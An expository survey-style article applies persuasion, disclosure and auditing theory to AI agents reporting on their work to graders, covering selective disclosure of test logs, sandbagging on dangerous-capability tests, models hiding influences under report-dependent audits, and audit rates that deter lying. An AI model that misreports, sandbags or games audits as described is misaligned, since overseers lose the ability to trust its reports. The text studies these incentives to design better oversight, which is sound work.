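Updating the weights can change what a report means while the grader still relies on the old record. Suppose the grader approves reports of "correct" as long as approving all such reports so far would have given it a positive total. The agent reports honestly on the first 4/7 of the jobs, then reports every remaining job as correct. Its record stays good enough until exactly the end, so it wins approval for 60 percent of all jobs. The grader approves as many broken jobs as it would under the constant policy, but nearly all its mistakes come after the change.

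The agent can't beat 60 percent here by timing its changes better. Lin and Chen prove that no strategy earns the agent much more than U* against a learning grader with low "swap regret", even if the agent knows the grader's algorithm and adapts to it. Swap regret is how much more the grader would have earned by consistently replacing each decision with another, such as every approval with a rejection. If the grader has only two decisions and keeps ordinary regret low for each kind of report, its swap regret is also low, because rejecting wherever it approved amounts to always rejecting.

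An agent can exploit a grader who has three options and chooses among them by their total past payoffs. In Lin and Chen's example, states A and B are equally likely, and the grader can bet on A, bet on B or take a safe option worth 0. A correct bet on A earns the grader a tiny amount, a correct bet on B earns 1, and a wrong bet loses 1. The agent gains 2 when the grader takes the safe option in state B and loses 2 when the grader takes it in state A. Under full commitment, the agent can't average more than 0.

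For the first half of the rounds, the agent sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and the grader learns to bet accordingly. The agent then switches the signals. After signal 1, the small credit for betting on A soon runs out, but betting on B still has a large deficit from the first half, so the grader plays safe just when the state is B. After signal 2, it goes on betting on B almost to the end. The agent averages about 1/2 per round. (The paper's payoff table gives the agent −2 for a bet on B in state A, but the calculation requires 0.)

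### Holding the grader to a stricter standard

So far, the grader has read the report and then approved whatever was worth approving. Suppose instead that it commits to a higher approval threshold before the agent chooses a policy, even though the grader's costs haven't changed. An agent that can commit then aims for the new threshold.

| Announced threshold | Broken jobs passed off | Approval rate | Jobs the grader judges correctly |
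|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% | 97% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 100% |

The agent gets the whole benefit of its reports if it moves first and the grader responds, but a grader that moves first can take nearly all of that benefit for itself. To do this, the grader must stick to the threshold it announces, which is difficult. If it has announced a threshold of 0.9 and the agent offers reports that are right 55 percent of the time, the grader does better by approving them than by rejecting them. An agent that expects the grader to give in will ignore the announcement. A developer who writes the threshold into the reward before training begins is therefore in a stronger position than a reviewer who decides job by job.

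A strict threshold also works only if the agent can supply strong enough evidence. If the agent has only the imperfect test log described earlier, the posterior never rises above 0.66. With a threshold of 0.75, the grader would then reject everything, and the grader's accuracy would fall from 83 to 70 percent.

No grading rule helps against cheap talk. The agent sends whichever report is most likely to be approved, whether the job is correct or broken, so both kinds of job win approval equally often and the grader can't do better than reject everything. Committing to a rule becomes useful to the grader if some reports are harder to produce for broken jobs, as with evidence that an agent can withhold but not forge. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, and later Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, studied communication with such evidence. Lipnowski and Ravid note that much of the work in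 this area looks for conditions under which the grader can do as well without commitment as with it.

### Promising not to use a result

A grader's commitment can also concern what happens after the evaluation. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities and may restrict those that score highly, which gives a model that benefits from deployment a reason to underperform. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, works out how large this effect is in a simple model. An agent with capability η chooses a performance level a between 0 and η. With probability u, the score enters the deployment decision, and each point of performance then lowers the chance of deployment by k. If B is the present value of later deployment to the agent and d is the chance of deployment when the score plays no part, the agent maximises

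−(η − a)²/2 + B(d − u × k × a)

The first term is its cost of performing below its capability. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = η − B × u × k

or zero if that is negative. Take an agent with η = 0.8, B = 1 and k = 0.5. It scores 0.3 if the developer always uses the result, 0.6 if the developer uses it 40 percent of the time, and its true 0.8 if the developer never does. The evaluation measures performance perfectly in all three cases. Making more use of the score lowers the performance that it measures.

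In the first case, a developer who knew B could add the missing 0.5 back to each score. This would fail for agents with capabilities below 0.5, which would all score zero, and developers are unlikely to know how much an agent gains from deployment. Some experimental evidence supports the incentive itself. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that a model's rate of deliberate underperformance on a supposed dangerous-capability test rose from 43 to 96 percent of questions after it was taught that evaluators penalise high scores.

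Tian assumes that the developer can commit to how it will use the result, and leaves limited commitment to later work. In the same formula, an agent that sees a 20 percent chance of the developer breaking a promise not to use the score behaves as if u were 0.2, and scores 0.7. Doubts about the developer's promise therefore reduce performance gradually, whereas doubts about the agent's reporting rule had no effect on approval until credibility fell below 4/7, when approval collapsed. If the developer keeps its promise, it learns that the agent's capability is 0.8 but cannot restrict deployment on that basis, which is often the reason for running a dangerous-capability test.

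## Disclosure of evidence that can be withheld but not forged

The coding agent could not win any approvals when it could make any claim without penalty and the grader had no way to verify it. Suppose the testing machine now signs each log, so the agent can withhold a log but can't alter one. The grader can then infer that a withheld log is bad, because an agent with a good log would have shown it.

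Let x be the quality of a job, as recorded in its signed log. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent knows x, and the grader gives a grade equal to the quality they expect.

### How silence unravels

Suppose agents show only logs above 0.9. The other jobs have an average quality of 0.45, so an agent that withholds its log gets a grade of 0.45. Every agent with a log between 0.45 and 0.9 would get a higher grade by showing it. Once they do, withholding a log brings a grade of only 0.225, and the agents above 0.225 start showing theirs. This continues until every agent shows its log except one whose quality is 0, which gets the same grade either way.

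Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who truthfully says that a box holds "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven", and a seller who says nothing must have an empty box.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof that every job's grade must equal its quality. An agent whose job has quality x can always get a grade of x by showing its log, so whatever it reports instead must receive at least x. Grades and quality also have the same average over all jobs, because the grader's expectations average to the prior. Since no grade is below the job's quality and the averages match, no grade can be above it either.

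Besides signed logs, the argument requires the grader to know that the agent has a log. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Showing the log must not itself burden the agent, and the grader must be sceptical when the agent withholds it. The agent must also gain from every increase in the grader's estimate, which it does not when there is a pass mark.

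### A pass mark stops the unravelling

Milgrom's buyer purchases a little more whenever expected quality rises, but a reviewer with an approval threshold changes the decision only when expected quality crosses it. Suppose the reviewer approves work with an expected quality of at least 0.75, and the machine can also sign vaguer certificates, such as "quality is at least 0.5". If every agent above 0.5 presents that certificate, their jobs average 0.75 and the reviewer approves them all. Half of all jobs are then approved, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. An agent at 0.9 has no reason to prove its exact quality, since its job is approved anyway, and an agent at 0.4 can't get the certificate.

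A grader who reads "at least 0.5" as "exactly 0.5" would reject those jobs, and agents above 0.75 would then show their full logs. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how graders have come to read the certificate. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) describes a general result by Titova and Zhang for agents that care only about the grader's action. Such an agent can earn its full-commitment reward with verifiable evidence if and only if some best policy is not random and the agent would not gain by proving the state.

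The 60 percent policy from the original example does involve randomness, since it passes off three in seven otherwise identical broken jobs as correct. If the agent knows which jobs are correct and can prove it, every agent with a broken job would choose whichever report wins approval, and the grader would stop trusting that report. Then only the 30 percent of jobs that are correct would be approved. The grader can protect itself in the certificate example too, by asking for the log and rejecting any job that comes with only a summary.

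### When the agent may have no evidence

Logs also go missing for innocent reasons, such as a crash before the tests finish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the standard version of his model, the manager sometimes has no information and can't prove this, so a manager with bad news can pass for an uninformed one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a receiver who is uncertain about what the sender knows as well as about the facts.

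Let p be the probability that the coding agent has no log, whatever the quality of its work. Agents with logs below some threshold T stay silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives T from the fact that an agent exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so T equals the grade for silence:

T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × T²/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

The denominator is the share of jobs that arrive without a log, including those whose agents are hiding one. The numerator is the total quality of those jobs. With an even chance of having no log, the equation becomes

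T² + 2T − 1 = 0

so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Agents hide 41 percent of the logs they have. About 71 percent of jobs reach the grader without a log, and in 29 percent of those the agent is hiding one.

For other values of p, the threshold is √p / (1 + √p), which falls slowly as missing logs become rarer. Agents hide results below 0.24 if one log in ten is missing, and below 0.09 if one in a hundred is missing.

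The grader can't fix this by becoming more suspicious. Smith notes that the equilibrium grade for silence is already the lowest that any rule for hiding logs could justify. The average grade remains 0.5, so the persuasion gain is zero even though the grader has lost information. Hiding bad logs raises the grades of the agents that do it and lowers the grades of agents that have no logs, which get 0.414 for work that averages 0.5.

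### When disclosure costs something

In the NumPy example, the grader disliked long logs, so the agent lost part of its grade by proving success. Suppose every agent has a log but loses c from its grade by showing it. An agent whose result is at the disclosure threshold T does equally well by disclosing, which earns T − c, or by staying silent, which earns T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, agents hide results below 0.2.

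The cost of disclosing also makes agents worse off, because their average grade is 0.5 with or without disclosure. Smith points out that they would prefer to commit never to disclose.

The two obstacles reinforce each other. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both as a cost that only the sender knows. In Dye's case, that cost is either zero or infinite. With an even chance of having no log and a disclosure cost of 0.1, a formula from the paper gives a threshold of about 0.52.

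Full disclosure can occur even when showing a log reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is a tenth of the job's quality, x, the agent discloses when 0.9x is at least P, the grade for silence. The silent jobs then have quality below P/0.9 and average P/1.8. P can equal that average only if it is zero, so the agent discloses every log. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to company earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models rule out but differences in disclosure costs between firms can explain.

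### Graders who don't read silence as bad news

A naive grader gives a silent job the average grade of 0.5. The agent then shows logs above 0.5 and hides the rest, for an average grade of

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

This is a persuasion gain of 0.125 under a linear grade, even though every agent has a log and can show it for free. If half of the graders are naive and the agent can't tell which kind it will get, it hides results below 1/3 and gets an average grade of about 0.56.

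Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, cite experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues as evidence that people correct too little for selective disclosure. They add that these experiments don't show that people ignore it altogether, so the half-naive case may be closer to real graders. A fixed reward model poses a similar problem, because its score for a missing log doesn't change as the agent learns to hide more.

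### Repeated tests with a known number of runs

So far each job has had at most one log, but an agent that can rerun its tests can choose which of several logs to show. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N observations. In equilibrium the seller shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one shown.

The coding agent did something similar when it ran its imperfect tests three times and highlighted one clean run. A clean log chosen this way is weaker evidence the more runs there were.

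| Number of runs | Correct posterior after one clean log |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.32 |

If the grader can read all the logs and knows how many runs there were, it can count each missing log as a failure, and the agent then does best to show every clean one. With three runs, the posterior is 0.52 after two clean logs and 0.03 after only one. A grader who approves when the posterior is at least 0.5 judges about 92 percent of jobs correctly, compared with 83 percent when there is a single run. If the agent shows at most one log, the grader rejects everything and is right 70 percent of the time.

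### Extra tests the grader doesn't know about

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the agent announces a test, may then run others privately, and chooses which of the private results to show. The grader always sees the result of the announced test but may not know how many private tests the agent could have run.

In the paper's main example, the grader has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the agent. For the coding agent, these could be rejecting the program, releasing it to a few users and releasing it to everyone. The grader chooses limited release once the posterior reaches 1/3 and full release once it reaches 2/3. As before, 30 of 100 programs are correct.

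If the agent could promise to run no further tests, it would announce a test that passes all 30 correct programs and 60 of the 70 broken ones. The grader would then give a passing program exactly a 1/3 chance of being correct, so all 90 passing programs would get a limited release. The average reward would be 1.8, compared with 0.9 under full disclosure.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the agent can run one more test. After a pass, an agent with this option would run a test that settles whether the program is correct and show the result only if the program is correct. This raises its reward for correct programs from 2 to 3 without lowering its reward for broken ones. On average, 15 of the 90 programs that pass would come with proof that they are correct. Only 15 of the remaining 75 would be correct, so the grader's posterior for them would be 0.2 and it would reject them all. The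 paper proves that no equilibrium gives the agent 1.8 here.

The agent can avoid the problem by announcing a stricter test, which passes the 30 correct programs and only 15 broken ones. After a pass, the grader believes the program is correct with probability 2/3 and grants it full release, so the agent gains nothing from further tests. The average reward is 1.35, and the grader releases 15 broken programs instead of 60.

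The paper calls a posterior credible if, once the grader holds it, the agent could not gain by proving any state that is still possible. In the example, posteriors strictly between 0 and 2/3 are not credible. When the agent prefers higher actions and the grader takes higher actions the more optimistic it is, as in the example, the agent can earn its full-commitment reward under every possible uncertainty about extra tests only if every posterior its best announced test can produce is credible.

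The grader's uncertainty about how many tests were possible also matters. If the grader knows that exactly five more tests were possible, the agent can prove it is hiding nothing by running five uninformative ones and showing all the results. It then earns its full-commitment reward in every equilibrium. If the grader is nearly sure of the number, some equilibrium still gives the agent close to that reward.

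When some posteriors are not credible, wide uncertainty about how many tests the agent can run rules out the full-commitment outcome. An agent that can run one more test than another can copy the other's strategy and use the extra test to look for proof of correctness. If the full-commitment outcome held, most extra tests would therefore raise the agent's expected reward by a roughly constant amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, these gains would add up to more than the highest reward available.

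None of this protects a reviewer who only approves or rejects. Under the 60 percent policy, the reviewer's probability that the work is sound ends up at either 0, where the work is certainly broken, or 0.5, where the reviewer already approves, which is the best outcome for the agent. Both posteriors are credible, so the policy survives in some equilibrium whatever the reviewer believes about hidden tests. But if the agent might have run any number of tests, there is also an equilibrium with full disclosure. In it, the reviewer assumes the worst whenever the evidence leaves room for doubt, because the agent could always be hiding one more result.

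### Persuasion with private tests only

Arieli and Stewart also remove the announced test. Their agent doesn't know the state in advance. It designs its tests in private, runs as many as it can, and shows any results it likes. The grader doesn't know how many tests were possible and sees a test's design only if the agent shows its result. Even so, if the agent cares only about the grader's action and can always run at least one test, some equilibrium gives it the full-commitment reward.

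Suppose the coding agent can run one or two tests with equal probability. It chooses a test that every correct program passes and that broken programs pass with probability y. It runs the test as often as it can and shows a pass if it gets one. To win approval for 60 percent of jobs, it needs three in seven broken programs to produce at least one pass:

[(1 − y) + (1 − y)²] / 2 = 4/7

This gives y of about 0.32. Taken at face value, a pass would raise the posterior to 0.57, but the grader allows for the possible second attempt and arrives at exactly 0.5, so it approves. The agent makes its test stricter by just enough to offset the grader's suspicion. It can't gain by switching to an easier test, because the grader could tell from the result which test it used and reject the job.

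This agent chooses what evidence will exist, so it can persuade where the agent with known quality could not. Unravelling leads the agent to disclose evidence it already has, but doesn't make it run a test that would settle the question.

The result requires an action that punishes unexpected disclosures. Rejection always does this if the agent cares only about approval, but there may be no such action if the agent's preferences depend on the state. The result is also weaker if the agent might be unable to run any test. Because the 60 percent policy never rejects a correct program, Arieli and Stewart's condition rules out the full reward if there is any chance of this, though the loss can be small. If one job in ten goes untested, the grader rejects those jobs and sees evidence for only 27 correct programs, so the approval rate can't exceed 54 percent.

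In the three-action example, Arieli and Stewart's main theorem seems to contradict *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* because it lets the grader reject a program after an unexpected proof that the program is correct. When Arieli and Stewart require the grader to believe such proofs, their condition for this kind of agent becomes the same as the credibility condition.

### Complete logs and registered tests

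A complete log records every run, so the agent can't rerun a test until it passes and present the pass as its only attempt. Under the one-or-two-test policy, the grader would learn which passes came from a second try. But the log doesn't restrict which test the agent chooses, so an agent that knows its runs are logged can pick a test that broken programs pass with probability 3/7, run it once, and get back to 60 percent approval.

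Registration has the same weakness if the agent registers a test of its own design. Registering such a test amounts to the public commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and it can even help the agent. In the three-action example, a rule against unregistered tests would let the agent drop its stricter test and return to the one that passes 60 broken programs. The grader does better if it chooses the test, because even one run of the imperfect tests improves its accuracy, unlike the agent's 60 percent policy.

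Registration also depends on enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that only 40.9 percent of clinical trials that had to submit results to US regulators in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. For a coding agent, automatically logging every run would be more reliable than requiring the agent to report them.

### Rival informants

A second informed party can supply evidence that the first one hides. The idea goes back to 1986 work by Milgrom and John Roberts. Suppose two agents have access to the same signed logs, and one earns more when the grade is high and the other when it is low. The second agent will then reveal any failure the first hides, and the first will reveal any success the second hides. Even a grader who takes everything at face value can then reach the right grade, if the grader can take in all the evidence.

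Cao and Sun show how this can fail when each side selects from its own pool of evidence and the reader averages what it sees. In their example, a fifth of the observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If both get equal space, the reader estimates the average as 6.5.

One proposal is to give each observation a slot in advance and leave the slot empty if its owner withholds it. The first advocate can then fill only a fifth of its slots with 9s, while the second fills four-fifths of its slots with 4s. In a large sample, a fifth of the visible observations are 9s and the average is 5. Giving the advocates equal numbers of slots works here because both pools come from the same population. If one side's evidence is systematically different, the correct division may be unequal and may depend on the state, which the designer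 doesn't know.

Rivals can also choose what evidence to create. Yachbes and Tardos summarise a 2017 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, which identifies conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Suppose a critic earns 1 whenever the reviewer rejects a program. Under the 60 percent policy, it can test the 60 programs that the agent reports as correct and reveal the 30 that are broken, which lowers the approval rate to 30 percent, the same as under full disclosure. If the critic is instead rewarded for approvals, as the agent is, neither has a reason to reveal more, and the rate stays at 60 percent.

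The critic must be able to test the same programs and add its results to what the agent shows. Yachbes and Tardos note that Gentzkow and Kamenica allow the senders' signals to be correlated in any way. Hossain and colleagues found that when senders must choose their signals independently, even computing one sender's best response is NP-hard, so general predictions about such competition are difficult.

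The result by Collina and colleagues on competing AI models relies instead on the weighted-sum condition described earlier, which Yachbes and Tardos call the convex hull condition. Adding a critic that earns 1 for every rejection doesn't satisfy this condition, because that payoff doesn't depend on correctness either. The critic in the previous example still forces full disclosure, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

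A critic does satisfy the condition if its reward is 1 when the reviewer rejects a broken program, −1 when the reviewer approves one, and 0 when the program is correct.

| Reviewer's decision | Coding agent | Critic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves correct program | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects correct program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves broken program | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rejects broken program | 0 | 1 | 1 |

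The sum is 1 if the reviewer is right and 0 if wrong. But to reward this critic, the developer has to find out which programs are broken.

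## Auditing: how often to check, and which reports

Testing every program thoroughly would show a developer which ones are broken, but the agent's reports would then add little. Auditing takes less work because the developer checks only some of the reports. The agent is penalised when a check contradicts its report. If it can't predict which reports the developer will check, a few audits can change how it reports on every job.

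### The deterrence condition

Let V be the agent's gain from a false report that the grader accepts, L the penalty if an audit exposes it, and p the probability of exposure. Exposure also costs the agent the gain V. A false report is then worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, and an honest admission is worth 0, so honesty pays when

p(V + L) ≥ V

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive this condition for AI agents that justify their actions to one another. They also include the cost of writing each report. If a false report costs more to write than an honest one, the agent gains less from lying and the grader can audit less. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, but this is what its payoffs imply.)

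For the coding agent, approval is worth V = 1 and the penalty is L = 4, so it gains nothing by lying when the audit probability p is at least 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the agent is indifferent between lying and honesty, so the reviewer should audit slightly more often. An honest agent reports 30 of its 100 jobs as correct, so the reviewer checks six or seven of those reports and approves the 30 correct jobs. This is the full-disclosure outcome, reached without the agent having to commit to anything.

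A larger penalty allows fewer audits. A penalty of 9 requires a detection probability of 0.1, and a penalty of 99 requires only 0.01. But a trained agent learns from the rewards it happens to receive. At an audit rate of 1 percent, 50 false reports all escape auditing about 60 percent of the time, and a training step based on those 50 would reinforce lying. At a rate of 20 percent, all 50 escape only about once in 70,000 times.

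Economists study problems like this as "costly state verification", where one party can learn the facts only by paying for a check. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper is a classic, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied optimal auditing in insurance and redistribution in 1989. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) write in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that work in this tradition typically looks for rules under which agents report truthfully.

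### Audits that miss bugs or raise false alarms

If an audit finds an existing bug with probability d, the grader has to audit a large enough share a of the reports that a × d is at least V / (V + L). With V = 1 and L = 4, a must be at least 0.2 / d.

| Chance that an audit finds the bug | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| Below 20% | No rate is enough |

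The imperfect tests from earlier sections flag 80 percent of broken programs, so a reviewer who uses them needs an audit rate of 25 percent. They also flag 10 percent of correct programs. Each false alarm takes away the approval and adds the penalty, so at that audit rate, false alarms lower an honest agent's reward by an average of 0.125 per correct job.

False alarms matter more if the agent is deciding whether to do the work properly, because they reduce the reward for good work. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the condition for this case. In the notation used here, with f for the false-alarm rate, it is

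a × (d − f) × (V + L) ≥ V

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the required audit rate is about 29 percent. If one attempt in ten also has the opposite effect from the one the agent intended, the rate rises to 36 percent.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their audit scheme with two copies of GPT-4.1, a trader and a risk manager who audited 30 percent of the trader's proposals. Even if every audit worked perfectly, deterrence requires a rate of 33 percent with V = 1 and L = 2, and 67 percent with V = 2 and L = 1, so lying should have been the better strategy in both settings. Honesty should have been the better strategy with V = 1 and L = 4. The share of approved trades that broke the rules was 0.2 percent in the first setting, 0.4 percent in the second and 0 percent in the third. In the first, which was the main setting, the share stayed below 1 percent even without audits, so something other than the audits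 must have kept it low. The researchers had only described these payoffs in the model's prompt, not trained it on them. The risk manager also rejected unclear proposals by default.

### Audits that follow the agent's own report

A reviewer with time for only a few checks might use the agent's report to choose what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* how this can reward misreporting. In their setting, a language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To audit a rating, a verifier replaces that part several times and counts how often the answer changes.

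Let D be the true share of replacements that change the answer and r the model's rating. The model's penalty is the squared difference between r and the share that the verifier observes. This is a proper scoring rule, a payment under which an honest rating does best on average if the model can't influence whether an audit takes place. With n replacements, the expected penalty for an audited part is

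(r − D)² + D(1 − D)/n

The second term comes from sampling noise, and even a perfectly truthful rating can't avoid it.

If the verifier audits each part in proportion to the influence rating the model gives it, a part rated 0 gets no audit and no penalty. The model can then avoid all penalties by rating everything 0, and no other report can do better. A bonus for each verified part that the model reports as influential encourages overrating instead, because the model can collect it by giving moderate ratings to parts that had no influence.

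Zhang and colleagues prove that honest ratings are the model's only best response if each part has a fixed, positive chance of an audit, whatever the model reports. With audit probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, misreporting adds

Σ sⱼ(rⱼ − Dⱼ)²

to the expected penalty. The noise still costs the model something, but it can no longer reduce that cost by changing its ratings.

They also propose a mixed rule, in which the verifier spreads a fraction of the audit budget (the "floor") evenly over all parts and allocates the rest according to the ratings. They prove that honesty beats rating everything 0 once the floor exceeds a threshold that depends on the true influences. A floor of 10 percent was enough in almost all of their test cases.

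The theorem doesn't cover a model that hides only some of its influences. Suppose one part always changes the answer and another does so half the time, and the verifier has one audit with three replacements. The paper's formulas give these expected penalties:

| Ratings for the two parts | Audits follow ratings | 10% floor | Fixed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
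| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.167 |

With a 10 percent floor, the model earns more by being honest than by hiding both parts, but hiding only the second part earns the most of the three. Honesty beats hiding the second part only when the floor exceeds about 18 percent. Even then, rating the second part slightly below 0.5 earns a little more than the truth. The incentive disappears if each part either always changes the answer or never does, because then there is no sampling noise.

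In the experiments, a simulated agent chose its best ratings using influences measured in 4,000 cases. When audits depended on the ratings, it gave a rating of 0 to 36.9 percent of parts, although they had mattered, and rated the other 63.1 percent truthfully. With the bonus, it inflated the ratings of 63.1 percent of parts. The matching figures suggest that those parts had no influence. If so, the agent had hidden nearly every influence when audits depended on its ratings. Fixed audits made all its ratings truthful, and a 10 percent floor made about 98 percent of them truthful. Two other proper scoring rules gave similar results.

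Zhang and colleagues also offered five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models had to do little more than pick the largest number. They overwhelmingly chose to hide everything if audits followed the ratings, and to report honestly if audits were fixed. When the models had to work out the incentive from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. In repeated games with feedback, they shifted somewhat in the predicted direction. None of the models had been trained under these rules, and such training might teach a model the strategy without it having to reason about the incentive.

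### Which claims to audit

An audit rule can depend on the report without rewarding evasion if the reports that avoid audits also earn less. The coding agent can avoid an audit by admitting that its work is broken, but it then loses approval. The reviewer can therefore audit only the jobs that the agent reports as correct.

Das and colleagues work out the best rule of this kind for an agency that pays people according to what they claim. A claim of type k earns a payment pay(k), and an audit that exposes a false claim costs the claimant pen(k). To keep the value of falsely claiming k down to u, the agency has to audit those claims with probability

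[pay(k) − u] / pen(k)

This is the deterrence condition again, with u as what the claimant could get honestly and pen(k) in place of V + L.

In one example from Das and colleagues, half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4. Below an audit rate of 1/4, everyone claims 2, and above it everyone is honest. At exactly 1/4, those entitled to 1 are indifferent, so anywhere from none to all of them might lie. Das and colleagues evaluate each rule by its worst equilibrium for the agency. At a rate of 1/4, that equilibrium is worth 0.25 to the agency, while just above 1/4 the agency gets almost 1.875. No rate is exactly optimal, because the agency can always save a little by lowering any rate above 1/4 closer to 1/4.

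With more types, claimants below some cutoff lie and those above it tell the truth. A nearly optimal rule never audits the lowest claims and audits higher ones just enough to control the value of lying. Das and colleagues show how to compute it in time proportional to the square of the number of types. The rule may tolerate some lies. For instance, if most claimants are entitled to the highest payment, the agency can do better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to stop the rest from lying.

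A fixed audit budget can also make lying self-sustaining. Suppose the coding reviewer can audit only ten jobs in 100. If the agent honestly reports 30 as correct, the reviewer can check a third of those reports, which is more than enough to deter lying. If the agent reports all 100 as correct, the reviewer can check only a tenth, which is too few. Honest reporting sustains itself too, but an agent that begins training by claiming success on every job may never learn to stop. Das and colleagues prove that universal lying remains an equilibrium under every audit rule unless the budget exceeds a threshold. In this example the threshold is 20 audits per 100 jobs, although the reviewer would use only about six if the agent were honest.

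These results assume that audits always expose false claims. They also assume that the agency sticks to the rule it announces.

### Whether the auditor keeps checking

Once an agent reports honestly, audits still cost money but find nothing. An auditor who can stop will, and lying then benefits the agent again. A developer can prevent this by writing the audit rate into the training code. But if the auditor is itself a model in training, its audit rate depends on its own rewards.

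Agarwal and colleagues model such a pair. The agent, which they call the "solver", gains V from misbehaving and loses V + L if an audit catches it. The auditor earns C for catching a bad answer, pays K for each audit and loses F when it audits a good answer. With perfect audits, the only equilibrium is one where the agent behaves well with probability

(C − K) / (C + F)

and the auditor checks with probability V / (V + L). If V = 1, L = 4, C = 1, K = 0.1 and F = 0, the auditor checks 20 percent of answers and the agent misbehaves 10 percent of the time, just often enough to make auditing worthwhile.

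A harsher penalty doesn't improve the agent's behaviour in this equilibrium. If V + L doubles to 10, the auditor checks half as often and the agent still misbehaves 10 percent of the time. If the auditor's reward for a catch doubles instead, the agent misbehaves 5 percent of the time. Training may not settle at this equilibrium, since each model keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a third program, a controller, to change both models' rewards during training.

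They tested this with two copies of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other, the auditor, tried to write a test that the program would fail. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well the pair did on a separate set of problems. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. With fixed rewards, or without an auditor in training, the share ended at about 60 percent.

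Each result comes from a single training run. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with the controller submitted wrong programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for one trained with a simple fixed reward. The first solver also declined far more often and solved fewer problems. The researchers used reliable tests of correctness to assign the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only an audit can reveal whether a program is correct.

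For that case, they propose having a judge, such as a person, review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random reviews let the developer penalise an auditor that fails to flag bad answers. Suppose the judge is as accurate as the imperfect tests, and the auditor flags 60 percent of bad answers and 10 percent of good ones. If the judge also reviews a random 10 percent of unflagged answers, it reviews 64 percent of bad answers and 19 percent of good ones in total, which is enough to deter the agent when V = 1 and L = 4. If the auditor flagged nothing, the random reviews alone would be too rare to deter the agent, but they could still make flagging worthwhile for the auditor.

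When no one can verify the agent's reports, *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) finds that in the worst equilibrium, a fully committed grader does no better than it would without any communication. Partial commitment can help. Suppose the agent is a borrower who wants a large loan. Half the time, a fixed rule grants the maximum after the message "high" and nothing after "low". Otherwise, a person decides how much to lend based on what the message suggests about the borrower. The agent will use both messages only if they are equally profitable, so the person must lend nothing after "high" and the maximum after "low". This happens only if every good borrower says "low" and every bad one says "high", so the messages fully reveal which borrowers are good. The result sets aside the equilibrium in which the agent always sends the same message, which partial commitment can't eliminate.

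### Grading after the outcome is visible

A grader can also wait until the consequences of the agent's work are visible. Feedback then no longer depends on a prediction that the agent could influence. But waiting can be slow and can expose people to harm. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead simulate the consequences and show them to the grader before asking for a rating. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

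In the main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer can only ask about them. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, may give a high rating to a chatbot that falsely says one of the products has it. With hindsight feedback, the customer gives the rating after choosing a product and learning whether it meets the requirement.

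Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate both the customer's decision and its outcome. They argue that mistakes by the simulator don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator's prediction of each outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it can't make a bad purchase look good afterwards.

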